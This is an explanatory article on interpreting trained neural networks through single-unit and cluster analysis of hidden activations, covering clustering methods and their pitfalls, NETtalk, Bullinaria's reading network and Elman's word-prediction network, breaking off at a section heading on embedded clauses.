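# Explaining neural networks by single-unit and cluster analysis of their hidden activations

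## Hidden activations and how they are grouped

Single-unit analysis and cluster analysis are two methods of explaining what a trained neural network does by examining its internal activity. Both start with a record of how active each hidden unit is for each of many inputs. In single-unit analysis, also called local analysis, researchers examine one unit at a time to find which inputs produce which levels of activity. In cluster analysis, they group inputs that produce similar patterns of activity across a whole layer, then look for what the inputs in each group share. Researchers have used both methods since the 1980s, at first on networks with at most a few hundred hidden units, and now on language models.

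A neural network consists of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry compares the units to neurons and the weights to the strength of synapses. Input units receive the data, output units give the result, and hidden units lie between them in one or more layers. A hidden unit multiplies each incoming activity by its weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into its own activity level, which in many early networks is a number between 0 and 1. Training usually starts from random weights. The training procedure compares the network's output with the correct one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this over many thousands of examples. The designer picks the examples and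 the number of units, but nobody decides what a given hidden unit will respond to, so researchers have to find that out after training.

### Recording the activity

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, recorded hidden activations using a procedure that later work still broadly follows. Elman trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in simple sentences, then froze the weights, ran the whole sequence of about 27,000 words through the network again and saved the hidden units' activity at each word. The resulting table has one column per hidden unit and one row per input, and each row is an activation vector.

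An activation vector of 150 numbers can be treated as a point in a 150-dimensional activation space, with one dimension for each unit. Inputs that produce similar patterns lie close together. Their positions matter because the next layer of the network works on these same numbers. Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* uses this geometry to describe a network that reads English words aloud. The output weights pick out different regions of activation space for different speech sounds, and learning consists of sending each letter, in its context, to the right region.

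How much a single unit can explain depends on the kind of code the network has learned. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes local representations, in which each unit stands for one thing, and distributed representations, in which each thing is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. In the paper's example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. With a local code, this changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit but not those of the gorilla unit. With a distributed code, the patterns for the two animals overlap, so the same weight changes also make the network more likely to output that gorillas like onions. Similar patterns have similar effects, which is the main reason to expect groups of similar patterns to be related to the network's behaviour.

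Distributed codes can also be more precise than local ones, even though each unit is less specific. Suppose a set of units records the position of a dot on a plane, and each unit switches on when the dot falls inside its own circular zone. Hinton and colleagues measured accuracy by counting how many different on-off patterns appear as the dot moves a fixed distance. Accuracy is proportional to *n* × *r*, where *n* is the number of units and *r* is the radius of the zones, because larger zones overlap more and the dot crosses more boundaries. For a feature with *k* dimensions, it is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1), so doubling the radius in six dimensions multiplies the accuracy by 32. The scheme fails if many dots crowd together, since each zone then contains several. An analyst who looks at one unit learns only that the dot is somewhere in a wide circle, and needs the whole pattern to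 find its position. Elman likewise concluded that in word prediction, the activity of a single hidden unit may mean nothing by itself.

### Building a tree of similarities

Hierarchical clustering turns the table of activation vectors into a tree. Each vector starts as its own group. The procedure joins the two nearest groups, measures the distance from the new group to each of the others, and repeats until one group remains. In a diagram of the tree, the height of each join is the distance between the two groups joined, so low branches hold very similar vectors.

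The usual distance is the Euclidean one, the straight line between two points: square the difference on each unit, add up the squares and take the root. Take four inputs and a layer with only two hidden units, with activation vectors a = (0.9, 0.1), b = (0.8, 0.2), c = (0.1, 0.9) and d = (0.2, 0.7). The distances are:

| | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.14 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| **b** | | 0.99 | 0.78 |
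| **c** | | | 0.22 |

The two nearest points, a and b, join first, at 0.14, followed by c and d at 0.22. Joining the two pairs requires a rule for the distance between groups, called the linkage. Single linkage uses the distance between the closest members of the two groups, here b and d, and joins the pairs at 0.78. Complete linkage uses the distance between the farthest members, a and c, and joins the pairs at 1.13. Ward linkage makes the join that least increases the total squared distance of the vectors from their own group's average. Joining the two pairs adds 0.91 to that total, which the software library SciPy converts to a height of 1.35.

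All three rules give the four points the same tree and differ only in its heights. With more points, the rules can also produce different groups. For five vectors on a line, at 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6, single linkage adds one point at a time to a growing chain, so cutting the tree into two groups leaves the last point on its own. Complete linkage puts the first two points in one group and the last three in the other.

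### Averages and directions

k-means gives a flat division instead of a tree. The analyst chooses a number of groups, *k*, and the procedure places *k* centres among the points. It assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. With *k* = 2 the four points above end up with centres at (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.8). These centres are what a tree lacks: each is a typical pattern for its group, which the analyst can inspect unit by unit and against which a new input can be compared. k-means also copes with far more data. A million activation vectors have about half a trillion pairwise distances, and Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, describe the resulting trade-off in work on language models: hierarchical clustering yields coherent groups but its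 memory cost confines it to small data sets, while k-means scales well and may yield less coherent ones.

Principal component analysis describes activations by directions rather than groups. It finds the direction in activation space along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. In the four-point example, a single line running from "unit 1 high, unit 2 low" to the reverse accounts for 99.7% of the variance. Plotting points along such lines shows gradations that a tree does not show, such as an input that lies halfway between two groups. One line seldom accounts for this much of the variance in a large layer. In Bullinaria's reading network, which has 300 hidden units, the first three components account for 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of it. Sparse autoencoders,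 a recent method, also describe activations by directions, but learn a much larger set of them.

### Choices that change the result

Clustering starts with a choice of distance. Cosine similarity, a common alternative to Euclidean distance, compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their length. It treats (0.9, 0.1) and (0.45, 0.05) as identical, although they lie 0.45 apart. Sometimes the choice hardly matters. *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, on networks of Elman's type, reports similar clusters from a wide variety of measures, and Bullinaria got much the same tree after replacing Euclidean distance with the sum of absolute differences. But Bullinaria also noticed that the distances in the reading network were all nearly equal, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6 for the averaged vectors. Points in a space with many dimensions tend to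 spread out evenly, so the tree depends on small differences in distance. Cosine similarity has a similar problem, according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026). An overall bias in the data can dominate the similarity values, and correcting for the bias leaves values that bunch together near zero.

How the units are scaled can affect the groups more than the choice of distance measure. If the four-point example had a third hidden unit whose activity was 5 for a and c and 1 for b and d, then b would join d and a would join c, because the differences on the new unit would be much larger than those on the other two. Rescaling every unit to the same spread would bring back the original pairs. Both groupings are valid, but the first gives more weight to units with a larger spread, while the second weights all units equally. Language models contain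 units that dominate in this way. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), removing between one and five dominant dimensions completely changed which pairs of words in context counted as similar.

Averaging vectors before clustering makes large data sets manageable but can mislead. Elman averaged all the vectors for each word, reducing some 27,000 points to 29. Tony Plate warned that this could create groups by itself. The network's hidden activity depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow the same words, so their averages would be similar even if the network had learned nothing. Elman therefore also clustered all the individual vectors and found that no occurrence of a word landed in another word's branch. This shows that the averages had not mixed up the words, but it does not rule out that an untrained network would have produced a similar tree.

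Bullinaria's reading network, a descendant of the 1980s system NETtalk, shows another problem with averaging hidden activations. Clustering 65 averages, one for each main pairing of a letter with a sound, produced a tree with vowels, consonants and silent letters mostly in separate branches. Individual words did not separate as clearly, and for the letter "o", the averages were closer to one another than to the words they were supposed to represent.

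A single analysis can involve many such decisions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies the written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, a language model from OpenAI. It averages the activity in layer 15 over each sentence, which gives vectors of 2,880 numbers, and samples 25,000 of 153,622 sentences. It then keeps 100 principal components with 77.84% of the variance, rescales every vector to the same length and runs k-means with *k* = 12. It describes the clusters only after these steps, partly by comparing them with independently assigned labels. The agreement between clusters and labels is 0.131, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The clusters may well track something in the reasoning, but a sentence's cluster does little to predict its label.

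### Groups in data that have none

A clustering procedure always returns groups, even from data that has none. Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026), in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, ran k-means on artificial data sets of 2,000 points with six variables each. On random data it produced ten groups whose average profiles looked different enough to seem meaningful. Repeated runs from different starting points showed that these groups were spurious, since the groupings agreed at only 0.33 on an index where 1 means identical.

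Getting the same clusters on every run does not always mean the groups are real, though. When the variables were correlated, the points formed one long continuous cloud, and k-means cut it in half the same way every time, with an agreement of 1.00. The silhouette score was more informative. It is high when points lie much nearer to their own group than to the next, and it was about 0.26 for the halved cloud and about 0.82 for data with five real groups. Hidden units in one layer often correlate too, so a stable division of activation space is weak evidence that the network sorts its inputs into kinds.

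Picking the number of clusters, *k*, by eye can lead to the same mistake. A popular method is to plot the spread within clusters against *k* and look for an "elbow", the point after which adding clusters reduces the spread only slightly. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *The elbow statistic*, notes that many procedures for choosing *k* return more than one cluster for structureless data, and proposes measuring how sharp the elbow is and comparing it with those in artificial data sets of the same size that have no clusters. An ordinary significance test on the finished clusters is not a valid substitute, because the clustering procedure has already selected groups that differ. In *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026), such a test gave *p* = 0.000 for every feature of data without true clusters, while a test that accounted for the clustering step found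 no significant difference for most features.

### What would count as an explanation

Single-unit and cluster analysis agree in the four-point example. Unit 1 is high for a and b and low for c and d, and the clusters divide the inputs in the same way. The two methods can also give different results. For example, a network that tells whether two things match might have two hidden units that give (0.1, 0.1) or (0.9, 0.9) for a match and (0.1, 0.9) or (0.9, 0.1) otherwise. Neither unit alone gives any information about the answer, but each of the four clusters of activation patterns across both units corresponds to exactly one answer.

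Both readings can miss something the network computes reliably. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network trained to classify its inputs by two features, one simple and one complicated. The network classified both features correctly on inputs it had never seen. In its last hidden layer, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complicated one for around 5%. The leading principal components showed clear clusters for the simple feature and almost no sign of the complicated one, and most single units also responded to the simple feature. The share of variance a feature accounts for is therefore a poor measure of how much the network uses it.

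Whether an analysis explains a network depends on the aim. The most modest aim is to describe what the layer encodes, for example that a group of inputs with similar activation patterns are all vowels. A more demanding aim is to predict what the network will do with a new input from the cluster it falls in. Bullinaria's cluster tree described the layer reasonably well but failed to predict the network's behaviour. It placed "pint" beside "tint" and "give" beside "gibe", which suggests that the network would mispronounce "pint" and "give", but the network read every word in its training set correctly. The tree was misleading because it gave all hidden units equal weight, while the output weights make some units affect the output more than others. When Bullinaria measured the same activations along the directions set by the output weights, the long and short "i" sounds separated cleanly. Shultz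 and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, make the general point that a very active unit may contribute little to the output if its outgoing weight is small.

The most demanding aim is to explain what causes the output. Correct predictions are not enough, since two procedures can give the same answers by different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's own. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) ties causal explanation to control, so that the analyst should be able to name variables inside the network that can be used to steer it. Lampinen and colleagues apply a similar standard, calling a pattern of activity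 a representation only if the information can be read from it and changing it changes the behaviour in the expected way. The recording procedure can show only that the information is readable, because the analyst freezes the weights and saves the activity without changing either.

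## NETtalk: vowels and consonants in a network that reads aloud

NETtalk is a neural network that converts English spelling into speech sounds. It has to learn both rules and exceptions, because English spelling is only partly regular. Most words ending in "-ave", such as "gave" and "brave", have a long "a", but "have" does not. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) described how they trained the network and examined its hidden layer, first unit by unit and then by cluster analysis.

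### How NETtalk reads

The network receives seven letters at a time and outputs the phoneme, or distinct speech sound, for the middle one. The three letters on either side provide context. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. The network has 18,629 weights, counting an adjustable threshold for every unit. Text moves through the seven-letter window one letter at a time, and at each step the program picks the phoneme whose code is closest to the pattern on the output units.

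After training on the 1,000 most common English words, this network gave the right phoneme 95% of the time. A network with no hidden units levelled off at 82%, so the hidden layer matters mainly for sounds that depend on combinations of letters. A larger version with 120 hidden units reached 98% on the same words and, without further training, 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg also argued that the network had too little storage to be a mere word list. They estimated that its weights hold about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary takes up nearly 2,000,000. This rules out memorising the whole dictionary, but not necessarily the 1,000 training words, which at the same rate would need only about 100,000 bits. The network's performance on new words is better evidence that the hidden layer had captured general patterns of pronunciation.

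### Single units

Sejnowski and Rosenberg examined individual units by drawing the 80 activity levels for each letter of each word as a grid of squares, with larger squares for higher activity. For any given input, about 20% of the units (about 16) were highly active, and most of the others were nearly inactive. This ruled out both a local code, in which only a few units would respond to each input, and a code in which every unit would help represent every input.

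Many units responded strongly only to certain letters, sounds or pairings of the two. A few had a clear role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in more than one regularity, so knowing that such a unit is active narrows down the input but does not identify it. The network also did not depend on any one unit or connection. Adding random amounts of up to 0.5 to the weights, which had an average size of 0.8, hardly changed its performance.

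### The tree of letter-sound pairs

The cluster analysis tested the hypothesis that the hidden layer is organised mainly by pairings of a letter with a sound. For example, "c" as in "cat" and "c" as in "icy" are two different pairs. The training words contained 79 pairs. For each pair, Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged every hidden unit's activity over all the pair's occurrences, then clustered the 79 average vectors by Euclidean distance with complete linkage.

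The top division of the tree completely separated vowels from consonants. Among the vowels, different pronunciations of the same letter tended to group together. The consonants followed a mixed pattern that depended more on similarity of sound.

The network's behaviour fits the main division, which is between vowels and consonants. A version trained on a transcript of a child's speech at first produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. Later, it often confused similar sounds, such as the "th" sounds in "thesis" and "these", but it rarely confused a vowel with a consonant.

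Sejnowski and Rosenberg then repeated the clustering on three networks trained from different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, and no unit in one network could be matched by function to a unit in another. Yet the three trees had the same hierarchy, apart from some details. They concluded that the constant properties of a network lie in groups of units. They suggested that the same may hold for the brain, where a map of individual synapses might reveal little about function.

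Clusters can agree across networks even when individual units do not. If two hidden units swap places along with their weights, the network computes the same thing, but a unit-by-unit description of it changes. Distances between whole activation vectors stay the same because they add up the differences over all the units. More generally, two networks can spread a distinction over their units in different ways and still keep vowels far from consonants. Sejnowski and Rosenberg judged the agreement by eye; later researchers compared networks with numerical measures. The three networks also shared the same training words and output code, either of which could have produced the common tree.

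### What the output code supplied

The 1987 output code already contained much of what the tree revealed. Of the 26 output units, 21 stood for articulatory features, which describe how a speaker produces a sound. The code marked the "b" in "bet", for example, as voiced, labial (made with the lips) and a stop (made by blocking the air). It marked the "p" in "pet" the same way, but without voicing. Training therefore pushed the network to produce similar output patterns for consonants that sound alike.

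The output code distinguished vowels from consonants in two ways. First, three of the features gave the height of the tongue in a vowel. Every vowel had at least one of these features, and no consonant did, except a compound code for the opening sound of "one", which combines a "w" with a vowel. Second, the remaining five output units marked stress on vowels and syllable boundaries on the other letters. A network that learned this code had to separate vowels from consonants somewhere between input and output.

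The code does not account for the whole tree, though, because it described vowels by articulation but their averages grouped by letter. In their chapter in *Perspectives in Memory Research* (1988), Sejnowski and Rosenberg also acknowledged that the network starts with considerable "innate" knowledge in the form of the input and output codes, but none specific to English. The same sentence in their 1987 article has "without" in place of "with", apparently by mistake. The role of the codes later became part of a philosophical dispute. Verschure's *Taking Connectionism Seriously* (1992) used NETtalk to argue that such models apply new techniques within a symbolic approach.

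### A version without articulatory features

Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, removed the articulatory features. This version had 55 output units, one for each phoneme or special symbol, so the code for "b" was no closer to the code for "p" than to any vowel's. It had the same seven-letter window and 80 hidden units, and was trained on about 16,000 dictionary words (the paper also says 11,000). On 1,000 new words, it got 90% of the phonemes and 49% of the whole words right.

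Rosenberg recorded the hidden activity during this test and averaged it for each of 48 phonemes, leaving out cases the network got wrong. The distance between two phonemes was one minus the correlation of their average vectors. The distance between two groups was the average distance between their members, though complete linkage gave similar results.

Vowels and consonants again formed the two main branches, with only two phonemes out of place. The output code no longer distinguished vowels from consonants, so it could not have produced this division. Within the branches, the grouping was nearly the reverse of the earlier tree. Vowels now grouped by articulation, first by whether the tongue is towards the front or the back of the mouth and then by its height. Consonants grouped by their typical letter. The sounds that "t" helps to spell, as in "test", "thin" and "this", clustered together,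 and so did the two sounds of "g" in "guess" and "gin".

The two trees conflict less than they appear to. The 1987 tree used a separate average for each letter-sound pair, while Rosenberg pooled all the spellings of each phoneme, so his tree could not group vowels directly by letter. The change in the consonants suggests that their grouping by sound in the earlier tree came largely from the articulatory output code. This is uncertain because Rosenberg also changed the training set and the distance measure.

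The vowels also show a limit of trees in general. McClelland, Sadeghi and Saxe point out that an apparently revealing cluster tree can fit data that isn't really hierarchical, such as categories that cut across one another. Tongue position and tongue height cut across one another because every vowel has a value on both. A tree has to divide the vowels by one of them first and then repeat the other division inside each branch. Rosenberg's tree separated front vowels from back vowels, then high from low within each group.

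Factor analysis avoids this problem. Like principal component analysis, it describes many measurements by a few underlying dimensions, which the analyst then usually rotates to make them easier to interpret. Rosenberg applied it to ten simple vowels and found three factors that together accounted for 68% of the variance. The low vowels, as in "father" and "bat", scored highest on one factor, the back vowels of "lute" and "book" on another, and the front vowels of "Pete" and "bit" on the third. The neutral vowel of "about" did not fit this pattern, because it also scored high on the "front" factor.

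Rosenberg then checked whether the factors could reproduce textbook values for the position and height of the tongue. The fitted values correlated with the textbook ones at 0.96 for both. Some agreement was expected, because three factors give a lot of freedom in fitting ten vowels, but three unrelated sets of numbers would explain only a third of the variance on average, a correlation of about 0.58.

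### Errors and spelling

If the hidden layer places two vowels close together, the network should confuse them more often than vowels that lie far apart. Rosenberg tested this by recording what the network produced for each phoneme in the same 1,000 words, then applying the same clustering and factor analysis to the errors. The main groups were roughly front vowels, back vowels and vowels that are not high. The network tended to replace vowels with other vowels and consonants with other consonants.

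This supports the cluster analysis only weakly, because the network made few errors to analyse and the fits to tongue position and height narrowly missed statistical significance. Leaving the errors out of the hidden averages made the comparison fairer, since two vowels could not look similar in the hidden layer just because the network confused them.

Rosenberg next asked why a network with no information about tongues should organise vowels in this way, and looked for the answer in the dictionary itself. He counted how often each of the ten vowels is spelled with each letter and ran the factor analysis on these percentages, without using the network at all. Much of the articulatory pattern was already there:

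| Source of the factors | Correlation with tongue position | Correlation with tongue height |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activity | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Network's errors | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Spelling percentages | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Similar vowels have similar spellings. In the dictionary, the vowel of "father" is spelled with "o" in 67% of cases and "a" in 33%, and the vowel of "bought" with "o" in 58% and "a" in 42%. The vowels of "lute" and "book" are each spelled with "o" and "u" almost equally often. Since the hidden units receive letters, vowels that share letters produce similar input, and a network can place them near each other without information about their pronunciation.

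Spelling alone predicts tongue position almost as well as the hidden layer does. For vowel height, the spelling analysis reached a correlation of 0.79, but it used four factors, and four unrelated sets of numbers would reach about 0.67 on average. The result is therefore weak evidence that the spelling of single vowels contains any information about height. Rosenberg suggested that height may depend on several letters together, which would mean the network had combined information from across its window. He proposed testing this with a network that receives only one letter at a time, which should have more difficulty learning vowel height.

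Spelling may explain the division between vowels and consonants too. In Rosenberg's counts, letters other than "a", "e", "i", "o", "u" and "y" make up at most 0.1% of the spellings of any of the ten vowels, so vowel phonemes share letters with one another and hardly ever with consonants. Clustering the hidden activity of an untrained network would show how much of the division comes from the shared letters alone, but neither Rosenberg nor the 1987 study reports doing this. Rosenberg's network learned the categories without labels, but it learned them from regularities in English spelling, to which the analyst gave names such as "front" and "high".

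### Bullinaria's reading network

Bullinaria's network, a modified NETtalk with 300 hidden units, allows a closer check on whether the clusters match what the network does. Its input is a window of 13 letters. Like Rosenberg's version, it has one output unit per phoneme, and these units come in two sets because a letter such as the "x" in "box" stands for two sounds. The network learned all 2,998 one-syllable training words and pronounced 98.8% of 166 invented words acceptably. Bullinaria gave it about ten times as many hidden units as it needed in order to study partial damage, because a small network would have broken down too easily.

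Clustering sorted Bullinaria's averages well but misplaced exceptions such as "pint". It also grouped the average for "k" pronounced as "k" with the silent letters, and put the regular words ending in "-ind", such as "bind", on the wrong side of the division between long and short "i". When Bullinaria retrained the network with only 30 hidden units, the exceptions still fell in the wrong clusters.

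In principal component analysis, the first two components were also enough to separate vowels, consonants and silent letters, but they misplaced many of the same words. Reducing the network to 30 hidden units raised the variance explained by the first three components to only 17.4%, 11.7% and 8.6%.

Bullinaria also used multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a plane so that the ranking of the distances between them matches the original ranking as closely as possible. For the averages, the rank correlation with the original distances was 0.82, compared with 0.56 for the first two principal components. The map set apart a group of sounds spelled "ch", "ph", "sh" and "th" and moved exceptions towards the edges of their clusters, but it became less reliable as the number of words increased.

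### Finding a direction that the network does not use

Unlike these three methods, discriminant analysis uses the network's answers. The analyst labels each activation vector with the correct sound, and the procedure finds the direction in activation space that best separates the labelled groups. Bullinaria applied it to the long and short "i" and measured success by the share of variance along that direction that lies between the groups. A share of 1 means that each group falls on a single point along that direction.

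With 160 words, the share was 1.0000, and it was still 1.0000 when Bullinaria assigned the same words to two groups at random. Some direction always separates any two groups when there are 300 hidden units and only 160 points, whether or not the network makes the distinction. With all 511 training examples, the share was 0.98 for the real groups and 0.61 for random ones, but the direction failed on new words that the network pronounced correctly.

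More data did not solve the problem. Bullinaria generated 14,766 real and invented words, but the best direction for separating long and short "i" left a large overlap between them. Adjusting the direction step by step removed the overlap, but the words near the boundary were not those for which the network's output was uncertain. *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* reports that the same adjustment could also separate randomly chosen groups of training words.

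These directions can be compared with the one along which the network's output weights separate long from short "i". In the 300-unit network, the direction from discriminant analysis was 113 degrees from the output-weight direction, and the adjusted direction was 63 degrees from it. Both angles are closer to 90 degrees, which would mean no relation, than to 0, which would mean agreement. With 30 hidden units, the angles fell to 24 and 3 degrees, and no direction could sort the words into random groups any longer. Spare hidden units thus make it easier to find a distinction in the activity even when the network does not use that distinction.

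### Damage

When Bullinaria plotted words along the directions of the output weights, all of them fell on the correct side of the boundary between long and short "i". Exceptions such as "pint" lay close to the boundary, as did regular words with irregular neighbours, such as "hive". If this analysis is right, a damaged network should mispronounce these words first.

The simplest form of damage multiplies every weight and threshold by the same factor *γ*, between 0 and 1. A hidden unit whose total input was *x* now receives *γx*. As *γ* shrinks, the input approaches 0 and the unit's activity approaches 0.5 for every word. The same scaling at the output layer does not change which phoneme is chosen, so all the errors come from the hidden layer. In the plot, every word moves towards a common region along roughly parallel paths, and the words that start nearest to a boundary cross it first.

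The damaged network failed mainly on uncommon exceptions and tended to pronounce them as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make similar errors. The cluster tree misrepresented the intact network by placing "pint" beside "tint", but it indicated the kind of error that a damaged network would make.

Bullinaria compared six kinds of damage. Shrinking the weights by a fixed amount, adding noise to them, removing connections and removing hidden units all had effects similar to scaling. But capping the size of the weights moved different words by very different amounts, so closeness to a boundary no longer determined which words failed first, and it harmed exceptions no more than regular words. None of the six reproduced phonological dyslexia, in which people lose the ability to read invented words.

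These experiments are causal tests in that they change the network and observe the result. They favour the picture based on output weights over the tree, but they alter the whole network at once, so they cannot show that a particular cluster or unit is responsible for a particular sound. Bullinaria also used the plots to explain errors already found in an earlier study of damage, which is weaker support than a successful prediction.

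Contribution analysis is a more local measure. It multiplies a hidden unit's activity by its weight to an output unit to measure how much that hidden unit raises or lowers the output. If this contribution is larger than the total from all sources, removing the hidden unit reverses the result. In a simpler model that Bullinaria describes, every input pattern depended on at least one such contribution when the network had the minimum number of hidden units, but no pattern did when it had more than 150.

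## Elman's word-prediction network: grammar, or the statistics of the text?

NETtalk takes seven letters at a time as input and keeps no record of earlier ones. Elman's word-prediction network receives one word at a time, so it needs a memory to take earlier words into account. After training, clusters of its hidden activity matched nouns, verbs and several finer categories, although the input did not label these categories. Critics soon objected that averaging the activity could create such clusters without any learning, and that the clusters describe the training text rather than the network.

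### A memory of copied activity

A fixed window like NETtalk's is a simple way to give a network context, but Elman saw drawbacks. The window limits how much earlier input the network can use, and the same pattern in a new position becomes a different input. For example, the sequences 011100000 and 000111000 contain the same run of ones but share a 1 in only one position.

Elman used a simple recurrent network instead. It has an additional layer, the context layer, with one unit for each hidden unit. At each step, the hidden units combine the current input with the contents of the context layer, and the output units turn the result into a prediction. The program then copies the activity of every hidden unit into its context unit, ready for the next step. In symbols:

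*h*ₜ = *f*(*W* *x*ₜ + *U* *h*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the current input, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the hidden pattern from the previous step, and *f* converts each sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights *W* and *U* but not the copying. Because *h*ₜ₋₁ depended on *h*ₜ₋₂, the hidden pattern can retain traces of much older inputs. The design adapts an earlier one by Michael I. Jordan, which fed back the network's outputs rather than its hidden activity.

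Elman's first test was small enough for single-unit analysis. The network received a string of 0s and 1s in which every third digit was 1 if the two before it differed and 0 if they matched. One of its two hidden units became very active when successive digits were the same, and the other when they alternated. Networks that receive both digits at once find a different solution, so the way the input arrives can change what the hidden units respond to.

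### Predicting the next word

For the main experiment, Elman wrote a program that filled templates such as "human noun, eating verb, food noun" with words from a list of 29. Typical results were "woman smash plate" and "cat move". The program produced 10,000 sentences of two or three words and joined them without punctuation into one stream of 27,534 words. (The article also gives the total as 27,354 and 27,454.)

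Elman coded each word as a list of 31 numbers, with a 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. Two positions were spare. Any two codes are the same distance apart (√2), so "boy" starts out no closer to "girl" than to "smash". The network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units, 150 context units and 31 output units, and Elman trained it on six passes through the stream.

No network could predict these words with certainty, because many different verbs can follow "woman". At best, it can activate each output unit in proportion to how often that word comes next. The network's error was 0.88 when measured against the actual next word, which looks poor, since a network with all its outputs off would score 1.0. Elman therefore calculated the correct proportions by finding, for each word in the stream, all the sentences that were identical up to that point and counting which words followed.

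The network's outputs came close to these proportions, with a root mean square error of 0.053. The mean cosine between the outputs and the proportions was 0.916, where 1 would mean the network had all the relative frequencies right. Both figures are for the training sentences, so they measure how well the network had learned the statistics of that text, not how well it would handle new sentences.

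### The tree of words

Elman's tree, built from the average hidden vector of each of the 29 words, separated verbs from nouns. The verbs divided according to whether they require a direct object, allow one or never take one. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into humans and animals. The animals divided into large ones, such as "dragon" and "monster", and small ones, such as "cat" and "mouse". Among the inanimate nouns, breakable things and foods formed separate groups.

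The analyst supplied these labels. The network had no information about which things are large or alive, but in Elman's templates dragons and monsters smash things and eat people, while cats and mice do neither. Jay McClelland compared the task to learning a language by listening to the radio. Elman had built most of the categories in the tree into the templates. That makes the result easy to check, but such tidy sentences are a poor guide to how the method would work on real text.

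Elman then gave the trained network a word it had never received, "zog". He generated 10,000 new sentences with "zog" wherever "man" could occur, ran them through the network without further training and clustered the averages again. "Zog" took the position "man" had held among the other words. Elman suggested that people may use word order in a similar way to guess what a new word means.

The position of "zog" in the tree must have come mainly from the context layer. The word probably used one of the spare input units. If so, training had never changed that unit's weights, because it alters a weight only when the input unit is active. The word's own effect on the hidden units was then arbitrary. "Zog" was grouped with the human nouns because it followed the same words as they did, so the preceding words can determine a noun's place in the tree almost by themselves.

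### Averages that form groups by themselves

Plate's warning about averaging, which Elman printed in a footnote, depends on the same fact. Before the function *f* is applied, the total input to the hidden layer is the sum of one part from the current word and one from the context layer. Averaging over all occurrences of a word leaves the first part unchanged and replaces the second with the average context.

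In an untrained network, the first part is a random pattern for each word, so the patterns for any two words are about the same distance, *D*, apart. Two nouns that follow the same kinds of words have nearly the same average context, so their overall averages are still about *D* apart. A noun and a verb follow different kinds of words, and if their average contexts are a distance *E* apart, their overall averages are about √(*D*² + *E*²) apart. With *D* = 1 and *E* = 0.5, two nouns are about 1 apart, while a noun and a verb are about 1.12 apart. Clustering would then tend to group nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs, even though the network had learned nothing.

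Plate's remedy was to cluster the individual occurrences (tokens) and check that those of each word stay together, as they did in Elman's network. The upper part of the token tree also matched the tree of averages, and each branch was ordered internally. Most occurrences of "boy" at the start of a sentence grouped together, as did most of those at the end, where the preceding word determined the finer grouping. The branch for "girl" was arranged the same way. Elman took this as a way for a network to represent both a word and its particular uses without a separate label for each use.

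Plate's check is weaker than it looks, however, because the current word may affect the hidden units so strongly that its tokens group together even with random weights. One study found that the hidden vectors of a network that read strings of letters clustered by the most recent letter before any training. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, later gave random weights to a network with two hidden units, ran strings of up to eight letters through it and found that the hidden vectors clustered by the last two letters.

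The clusters form because each letter moves every point of activation space into one small region. The last letter determines the region, and the letter before it determines the position within the region. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková found in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* that when the starting weights are small, such clusters group recent inputs well enough to serve as the basis of a model that predicts the next symbol.

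The untrained network could therefore already have had both the branch for each word and the order inside it. But random weights don't explain why the branches for "boy" and "girl" lie side by side, which requires either similar contexts, as in Plate's argument, or learning. The token tree doesn't fully rule out similar contexts as the explanation, because joining branches involves comparing whole groups of tokens, which under many linkage rules amounts to averaging over tokens again.

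The verbs are better evidence of learning than the nouns. In Elman's templates, intransitive verbs such as "sleep" and verbs of perception such as "smell" both follow human nouns only, but only the verbs of perception take an object. An untrained network has no information about what usually follows a word, so it cannot use this difference to separate the two classes. The comparison is less clear because some verbs belong to several of Elman's classes. Clustering the same sentences in a network with random weights would show whether the clusters depend on training, but Elman does not report doing this.

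### Embedded clauses

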